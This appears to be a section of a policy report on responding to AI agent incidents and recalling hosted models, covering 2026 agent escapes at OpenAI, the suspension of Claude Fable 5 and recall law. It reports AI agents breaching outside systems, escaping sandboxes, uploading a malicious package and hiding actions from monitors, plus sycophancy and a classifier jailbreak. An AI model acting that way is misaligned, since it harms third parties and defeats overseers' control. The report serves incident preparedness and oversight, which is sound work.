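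Revoking an agent's credentials can be difficult because other software may share them. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), an article by an industry author, notes that nobody may know which of a shared token's permissions belong to the agent and which belong to programs that are still running. Unless each agent has its own short-lived credentials, staff must then choose between leaving the agent's access open and breaking the other programs. The article also advises testing the remaining credentials after a shutdown, since an agent's access can remain open for months after the agent disappears from the company's inventory.

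Responders also have to find the work the agent left behind and sort it by whether anyone can undo it. They need to deal with payments immediately but can leave half-written drafts for later. Other systems may also depend on the agent without anyone planning it. If the agent kept customer addresses up to date, the billing department might start sending invoices to the wrong places several weeks after the shutdown.

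While containing the agent, responders have to save the evidence investigators will need. Besides the agent's prompts, tools, logs and settings, SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends recording who gave the agent its authority, whom the agent passed that authority to, and where its outputs went. Responders can save most of this by suspending the agent and cutting its network connection, then copying its environment before deleting anything. If its accounts are still being used to do damage, responders should revoke the credentials before copying, because revocation seldom erases evidence.

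### The ten practices

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers much of this in ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

Preparation starts with technical controls (practice 1). Developers should give each agent only the access it needs, state its limits clearly in its instructions and, where possible, use each computing environment only once. An agent that needs a network should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Developers should also look for ways an agent could keep running after a shutdown, especially by copying model weights or using a model that nobody monitors. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations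 and vulnerabilities".

Under Practice 2, which covers people and procedures, developers should define what counts as an incident or near miss, score its severity, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report what an agent has done to them. They should also assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and go ahead only if senior leaders accept those risks. One assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review. This saves work but could hide a risk that only one run poses.

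To detect problems, developers should define each agent's boundaries and monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network (practice 3). They can also plant canaries, such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. Any use of the password reveals that an agent has gone where it should not. Practice 4 is to protect the monitors. Agents should not be able to interfere with monitoring software or logs, and testers should try to defeat the monitors before an agent does. Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's output, so developers should also treat that output as a possible attack on the monitor.

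When an incident occurs, practice 5 calls for developers to preserve the weights, environments, logs and the actions that controls blocked, which can show what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach would not have met this standard, because it relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack.

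Under Practice 6, which covers shutdown, software should automatically stop the agents involved and pause similar ones. Staff should then revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove anything that would let the agents return. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. A developer that waits for evidence of harm may wait a long time if its monitor is broken.

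Practice 7 sets conditions for recovery. Before restarting, the developer should:

- rebuild from versions it has verified
- patch or report the weaknesses the agent exploited
- check that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work
- verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains

The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning that recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions getting past a limit, the model may learn to respect the limit, or it may only learn to stop mentioning this in its reasoning.

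Reporting takes place during all the other stages. Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it only passed through them, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders (practice 8). They should make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and NSA about control incidents and near misses (practice 9). Where appropriate, they should inform the public as early as feasible (practice 10).

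The guidance is a good list of things to prepare, but it leaves many of the hard decisions to each company. The agencies ask developers to score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scores as an area for their own future work. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how severe an incident must be to justify stopping ten agents or ten thousand.

### An illustrative playbook

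The following example playbook is for an invented company that runs 2,000 research agents. A containment lead owns the playbook. The lead is on duty at all hours, does not work for the team running the agents, and can stop any agent without asking permission.

| Severity | Signal | Automatic action | Who takes over, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries something forbidden and a control blocks it | Pause that agent | On-call engineer, within 30 minutes |
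| 2 | An agent gets past an internal limit, agents use a forbidden channel, or a monitor fails | Pause every agent in the same run | Containment lead, within 10 minutes |
| 3 | An agent enters an outside system without permission, disables a monitor or copies model weights | Pause every agent using the same model and cut its outside connections | Containment lead, within 5 minutes, with the head of security |

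In the first hour of a level 3 incident, the staff would do the following:

1. **0 to 5 minutes:** Confirm from network records that the agents have stopped, without relying on the agents' own replies.
2. **5 to 15 minutes:** Revoke every credential the agents held or found, and cancel scheduled work that nobody could undo.
3. **15 to 30 minutes:** Copy the logs, environments and messages to storage the agents cannot reach, and lock the exact model version.
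4. **30 to 45 minutes:** Search other runs for the same signal and pause any that show it.
5. **45 to 60 minutes:** Call the affected organisations and the companies hosting any files the agents left, and give them the times, addresses and credentials involved.

The containment lead can stop agents but cannot restart them alone. A restart needs approval from the head of safety and an executive outside the research team. Both would first need an explanation of how the agents got out. The staff would then replay the incident 300 times against the repaired controls. If the controls stopped every attempt, the failure rate for that sequence could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. A separate team would therefore also look for other ways out, and the company would run 20 agents for a week before restarting the rest.

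The final test would be a "stand-down drill", a term used in Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Staff order the agents to stop, then check that they are doing nothing and can no longer access any systems. The article recommends testing agents together, since testing them one at a time may not reveal what they can do as a team.

Under this playbook, OpenAI would have paused the whole run at level 2 on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken control of an internal service. A separate team would then have looked for other ways out, and finding one might have delayed the restart, which came two days later. The playbook would also interrupt work often, because agents often test their limits. If level 1 pauses interrupted hundreds of harmless tasks a day, researchers would press for looser rules, so the company should regularly review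 which signals cause a pause.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work in 2026

The agencies published their guidance after the year's main pauses, so the companies could not have followed it. OpenAI still did some of what practice 5 calls for when it quarantined the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. This preserved the evidence and prevented another incident with the same model. The quarantine was relatively easy because no customer depended on the model.

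Stopping the training of future products costs a developer more. OpenAI first did so after the July breach. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the external evaluations was a reasonable response to the company's July incidents, which it blamed largely on a misconfigured set-up at an outside partner. The length of a pause does not show whether the problem is gone, so outsiders also need to know what the company had to demonstrate before it resumed.

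OpenAI's September pause is more informative because the company described how it tested its repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September and reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped that model's training run and paused other training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. Around the same time, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites, and some news reports gave this as the reason for the pause.

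Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

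This restart test was much better than the one in July because OpenAI looked for new ways out as well as closing the known one. Such testing is itself risky, since an agent that finds a way out may reach someone else's systems. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend using agents for these tests only where they could not harm critical systems.

OpenAI also decided for itself that the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the fixes. Under practice 2, the agencies recommend that outside evaluators assess a developer's controls and monitoring. A developer could also let an outside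 evaluator try to defeat the repairs before training resumes.

Better monitoring may matter more than stronger barriers. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. The July breach only partly supports her argument, because OpenAI had received several warnings but its staff did not connect them.

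### What other organisations have to do

The guidance is of limited use to the organisations that agents attack. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar points out that none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time, yet the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. He also notes that practice 6 tells developers to revoke credentials under their own control. If an agent has created an account in another company's system, that company has to find and close the account.

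He recommends that companies list every agent they use, with its owner and permissions, and keep a security contact that developers can easily find. After an incident, they should search for anything the agent left behind, such as new accounts, altered code or notes for other agents. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in persuading companies to do more, but these steps are cheap compared with rebuilding a system twice.

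Websites that host an agent's files or software also have to act. PyPI took about an hour to remove the malicious package that Anthropic's model uploaded, and 15 systems had installed it by then. Removing a package only protects future users, so a registry also needs a way to warn those who have already installed it.

Developers sometimes have to wait for the maintainers of software they use to release a fix. During its September tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the fault in the source code in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but released a new version only after OpenAI contacted them. A large company may be able to patch its own copy in the meantime, but many smaller users will not know that they need to.

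Notifying affected organisations becomes a large task when a developer reviews old records. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some may have had little idea how to respond, so a useful notice would list the accounts to close and the logs to save.

### Plans and exercises for larger emergencies

Companies write their playbooks on the assumption that they can still stop their agents. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider cases where they can't in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They argue for comprehensive emergency protocols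 because such a failure could disrupt essential services and infrastructure. The report is advisory and gives no one the power to order a shutdown.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Under their bill, companies that build the most powerful systems would have to keep a working technical means of shutting them down. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". A security executive told IT Brew that a universal switch would be nearly impossible, comparing it to shutting down the internet worldwide. That is a good argument against a single switch for all AI, but it is reasonable to expect a developer to stop the models it hosts. Developers should also test their switches regularly, given the reported failure in September.

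Exercises can reveal such problems before an emergency, though the known exercises have been small. In 2024, CISA held its first exercise on AI security incidents, where more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours discussing how they would respond to a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for cooperation between companies and the government, which it published in January 2025. The exercise focused on threats to the security of AI systems and the information they hold, but an agent can act without permission and compromise neither.

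At NIST's May workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour-long exercise like this can reveal, for example, that two managers each think the other can order a shutdown, but testing whether the order would work takes a technical drill.

The workshop report announces more exercises and changes to NIST's main guide to incident response. NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides for the workshop, says the second part focuses on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. The planned guidance would eventually apply far beyond the developers covered by the October practices, but MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines.

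### Incidents that cross borders

An agent running in one country can damage systems in another within seconds, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Under the October practices, voluntary reports go to US agencies. A foreign victim therefore depends on the developer or the US government to warn it.

After President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a direct channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned their next exchange for no later than November.

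A direct channel between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company during a test. Judging from its logs, the power company may think the US government ordered the attack. US officials could use the channel to quickly explain which company ran the agents, whether the agents have stopped, and which credentials the power company should revoke. For that to work, each government would need someone on duty who can reach its country's AI developers at any hour.

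Chinese officials might still doubt the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. The US could support its account with the agents' instructions and logs, but those might reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in American systems. The two governments could agree beforehand on the minimum evidence to share, such as the times of the attack, the addresses the agents used and proof that they have stopped. This evidence would help the victim contain the damage even if it did not settle whether a government ordered the attack.

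## Suspending and recalling a model that its developer hosts

Responders can contain a runaway agent by cutting off that agent alone. When the fault is in a hosted model that customers use every day, withdrawing the model is technically easy. It is harder for the developer to decide how much of the service to withdraw, from whom and for how long, so that the response fits the risk.

### Measures short of a shutdown

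In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a toolkit for developers who discover a danger after releasing a model. They call any restriction placed on the model in response a deployment correction, and sort the options into five groups.

| Correction | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain accounts, or admit only an approved list | The developer has to know who its users are |
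| Limits on volume | Cap the number of prompts per hour | A patient attacker can wait |
| Limits on features | Filter outputs, or shorten the text the model can take in | Some legitimate tasks stop working |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using outside tools | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power or delete it | Everyone loses the service |

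A developer can also roll back to an earlier version, so that users lose the newest version but still have a service. This works only if the earlier version does not have the same fault. When a developer cannot tell whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues suggest pulling several versions at once.

Developers can combine these measures. In one scenario the researchers invented, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts. Users then build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the culprits.

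The researchers divide the work into four stages. During preparation, the developer decides which signals will trigger a correction and who may order one, and agrees on backups with its customers. During monitoring and analysis, it collects evidence about the released model and separates real dangers from false alarms. During execution, it informs the relevant agencies, applies the correction and moves critical customers to their backups. Recovery and follow-up includes repairing the model, having outsiders test the repair, restoring the service and finding out why earlier checks missed the fault.

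O'Brien and colleagues also expected developers to hesitate to pull a model. A company that does so loses revenue, may break contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime, and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. It may also doubt that withdrawing the model is worthwhile if open-weight models will soon have the same dangerous ability. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few other products depended on them. The researchers worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model once many other products relied on it.

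### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update within days, without being ordered to. It finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of sycophancy, in which the model praised foolish plans and encouraged people's anger or doubts. Late on Sunday, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

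OpenAI later said that its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed to the sycophancy. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block future releases.

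OpenAI could roll back the model quickly partly because it still had the old version and customers had had only a few days to build anything on the new one. The flattery was also public and embarrassing, so the rollback served both the company's commercial interest and its users' safety. The disincentives O'Brien and colleagues described would matter more for a profitable model with a fault that few customers could see.

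### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

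Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, officials consulted the NSA about the findings and felt they had "proof", according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reporting. They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and made no commitment.

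At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

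Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, though the order did not require a shutdown for Americans. The software developer Simon Willison wrote a script that kept sending Fable 5 a greeting. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, about four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026). He then got an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

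The US government and Anthropic described the danger differently. Reuters, citing a copy of the letter, reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass. It argued that that standard would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

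Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the company and the government worked on the problem for the next two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocks the technique Amazon described in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A high block rate still leaves room for persistence. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of:

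1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer blocked the account after five failed attempts, the chance would fall to about 5%. An output filter therefore works much better when combined with limits on users, provided the attacker cannot easily open new accounts.

The repair also made Fable 5 less useful, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. According to its later support page, the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

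### Whether the order fitted the risk

The case shows that a developer can withdraw a widely available model in one evening. It is weaker evidence about models that people have relied on for a year, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, the same length of time as Galactica.

It also shows how poor preparation can make a suspension broader than the one ordered. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government ordered a limit on users, but Anthropic had to impose a shutdown because it could not tell its users apart. An approved list of verified organisations might have kept some customers online that night, and the partial return of Mythos 5 two weeks later worked roughly this way. Verifying everyone would have been much harder and would have meant millions of people handing over identity documents. Even then, a company that builds a product on the model may not know its own users'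 nationalities.

Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to address the danger. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, a hospital in Lyon would have lost access while a criminal in Ohio kept it. Restricting requests to find or exploit software flaws would have dealt with the reported bypass more directly, and a similar measure ended the suspension.

Whether any restriction was justified depends on what the bypass revealed. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If the government was worried about those particular results, suspending Fable 5 achieved little, because people could get them from other models. But Fable 5 differs only in its safeguards from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered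 too dangerous for general release. Officials could reasonably have taken one successful bypass as a warning that other bypasses might give users access to the dangerous abilities.

This argument supports a short suspension better than a long one. On the first night, officials might not have known how far the bypass reached, but they could probably have learned within days whether older models gave the same results, as Anthropic claimed on 12 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported the company's position on 14 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not publish, but on the public record 18 days looks too long.

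The conditions for restoring the models were the least clear part. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and future releases, and report malicious activity. These promises concern future conduct and don't include a test that the repaired model had to pass. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear what improvement the government was waiting for.

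O'Brien and colleagues had suggested an independent review before a withdrawn model returns. The reviewers could have published their criteria on the first day. For example, they might have required the developer to block the reported technique and its close variants in 99% of attempts, and an outside team to spend a week looking for a bypass that unlocked more serious abilities.

The commercial effects were much as the researchers had predicted in 2023. The shutdown was costly, and critics argued that it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It also changed how other companies released models. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. A staged release makes withdrawing a model less disruptive because fewer people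 depend on it. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

### Rating the severity of a bypass

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). Its four criteria can be tried on the Amazon technique, using Anthropic's own description of it.

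| Criterion | Low score | High score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts | Low, since older models gave the same results |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Possibly high |
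| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already well known | Possibly high |

The last two scores are uncertain, but Anthropic said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Many programmers might make that request without meaning to bypass anything. The overall rating depends on how the scale combines the criteria. SecurityBrief UK reports that, under the draft, a technique counts as severe only if it gives an attacker something that common tools do not, or if it lets someone carry out a harmful task with much less skill, time or money. A bypass that is easy to find but gives an attacker nothing new would get a low rating, which seems right.

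A behaviour's rating can change over time. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a great advantage, but one that finds it today gives them none, because ordinary scanners and existing models can find it too.

This moving baseline keeps developers from treating existing risks as emergencies. But if several companies release models that can break into hospital networks, a bypass that unlocks the same ability in another model adds little risk, so its rating falls even though hospitals are in more danger than before. Governments would also need to measure the total risk from all available models.

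A rating's reliability also depends on who gives it. Anthropic would presumably rate bypasses of its own models, so an outside body should be able to check the more serious cases. The company has tied the scale only loosely to action. It promised to start deploying mitigations immediately for the worst class, such as a bypass that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but that doesn't establish when a developer should suspend the model, which was the main disagreement in June.

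Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 to find bypasses earlier. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme because researchers can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies about a technique they report. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so someone who finds a way to get help with a biological weapon has to report it elsewhere.

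### Legal powers to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Switching off a hosted system for existing customers therefore counts as a recall, even though they have nothing to return.

Article 93 lets the European Commission act against general-purpose models. Where necessary and appropriate, it may request that a developer:

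- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers. It can fine a developer that refuses a request. By early December 2026 it had not announced any request under this Article. The Article gives developers more warning than Anthropic had, but it sets no timetable and does not specify how much evidence the Commission needs before it can request a recall.

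The US has no general law for recalling an AI model, so the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has done so fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies in this way.

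Lawyers raised several objections to the order. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, one rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. The essay also says that software already widely distributed may be exempt.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything at all. When a user in Paris sends a request and receives an answer, the model stays on its host's computers. Lawfare explains that the government could treat some answers as controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use certain products, including software for cyberattacks. But it also says it is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the controls, which left the question open.

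Other US agencies have authority over parts of the problem. The road-safety regulator can order a recall of a car because of its software, and the Food and Drug Administration can do the same for a medical device, but neither oversees general-purpose models themselves. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete models. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models that the company had built from users' photos without proper consent, but the process took far too long for an emergency.

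In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The export control fell short of this standard in at least one respect, because the department did not publish the order or explain its reasons, and customers could not judge how long the suspension might last.

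### What a vehicle recall contains

Car regulation, including the regulation of driverless cars, offers a template for such a process. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet.

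California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless service nationwide. In early November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise ran the fleet itself, so it could install the corrected software without customers having to bring in cars, much as an AI developer can update a hosted model.

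The state stopped the immediate danger by suspending Cruise's permits, while the recall, under federal law, put the fault and its repair on record. Cruise's recall report identified the affected vehicles, the faulty collision-detection software, the remedy and the events that led to the recall. Cruise issued the recall even though it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen only once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

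US law sets out most of the steps of a vehicle recall in advance. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. It must notify owners, repair the defect for free and report how many vehicles it has repaired. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, the agency can investigate, hear its arguments and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. The process depends on honest reports. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

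A similar process for AI would have resolved many of the questions about Fable 5. The government could have suspended the model for 72 hours while experts examined the bypass, then either lifted the order or published its findings and the conditions for the model's return. Anthropic could have appealed to a court. Unlike a notice about a faulty brake, the public notice would have had to leave out the technique, because describing a jailbreak can help attackers.

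Legislators would still have to define a defect. Cars normally have working brakes, but every current AI model has some narrow bypasses of its safeguards, so a bypass alone cannot count as a defect. A severity scale could help if the law specified which rating justifies a suspension and let someone other than the developer assign the rating.

### Fallback plans for the people who depend on a model

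A hospital might use a model to sort 600 referral letters a day by urgency, with staff spending a minute checking each result, or ten hours a day in total. If the developer suspended the model, staff would have to sort the letters themselves. At six minutes each, this would take 60 hours a day. With only 20 hours of staff time available, they could sort 200 letters a day, and after an 18-day suspension 7,200 would be waiting. Some of the patients referred in those letters could be seriously ill. The hospital therefore needs a way to pick out the urgent letters without the model, such as asking the referring doctors to mark them.

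O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their critical customers to agree on such plans before a model goes into use. Depending on the danger, an approved customer might keep its access, move to an earlier model, or fall back on ordinary software or human staff. They would write these arrangements into contracts. They also recommend exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early. Developers could reduce the cost of suspending or recalling a model by pooling their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance.

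An organisation first has to find out where it uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for connections inside sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. A program that requests a suspended model by name may stop working. Willison's script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, but no response from that model.

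Some suppliers handle the switch for their customers. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that it moved its agents to Opus 4.8 and left them there after Fable 5 returned unless customers chose to switch back. This avoids a second sudden change. But a substitute may make different mistakes, and Greenberg Traurig warns that it may need its own review under a company's policies, contracts or industry rules. A hospital should therefore test its backup model on a few hundred old letters before relying on it.

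The backup should also be unlikely to fail at the same time as the main model. An older model from the same developer was enough in June, because the order named only two models. An older model would not help if a regulator suspended the whole company, or if a newly discovered bypass affected all of its models. A second developer's model protects against more of these cases but costs more to maintain, and it could become overloaded if thousands of other customers had chosen the same backup.

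Individuals can depend on a model too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users protested that they had lost a companion. The company restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It could do so safely because it had withdrawn the model as a product decision. If it had withdrawn the model because of a danger, users protesting in the same way would have pressed it to restore the model too soon. A developer in that position would need to explain the danger to users in plain language and direct anyone in distress to human support.

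Organisations can test their plans before an emergency. A hospital could switch the model off for one quiet morning, with extra staff on hand, and measure how many letters the staff sort and whether they find all the urgent ones.

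## Models that cannot be recalled

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the US government's order on 12 June 2026. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any company can download and run on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. If GLM-5.2 had turned out to be dangerous, neither Z.ai nor any government could have withdrawn it.

### Why a recall fails

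When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the ability to shut the model down, log its use or install a fix. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible if the model has dangerous abilities.

Suppose 10,000 people download a model in its first week, and 99.9% of them delete it after a recall. Ten people still have copies, and any of them can put the model back online.

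A recall notice can still help with accidents. If a model sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a hospital that hears about the fault will want a corrected version. But the developer may have no list of users to notify, and someone who uses the model for fraud will ignore the notice. In September, the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but received no reply, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Even if Moonshot had corrected the model, copies already downloaded would have kept the weakness.

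Recall also fails for stolen weights and for software that uses a model to copy itself between machines, though for somewhat different reasons.

| | Published weights | Stolen weights | Software that copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | Each holder, for one copy | The thief and anyone the thief shares it with | The owner of each infected machine |
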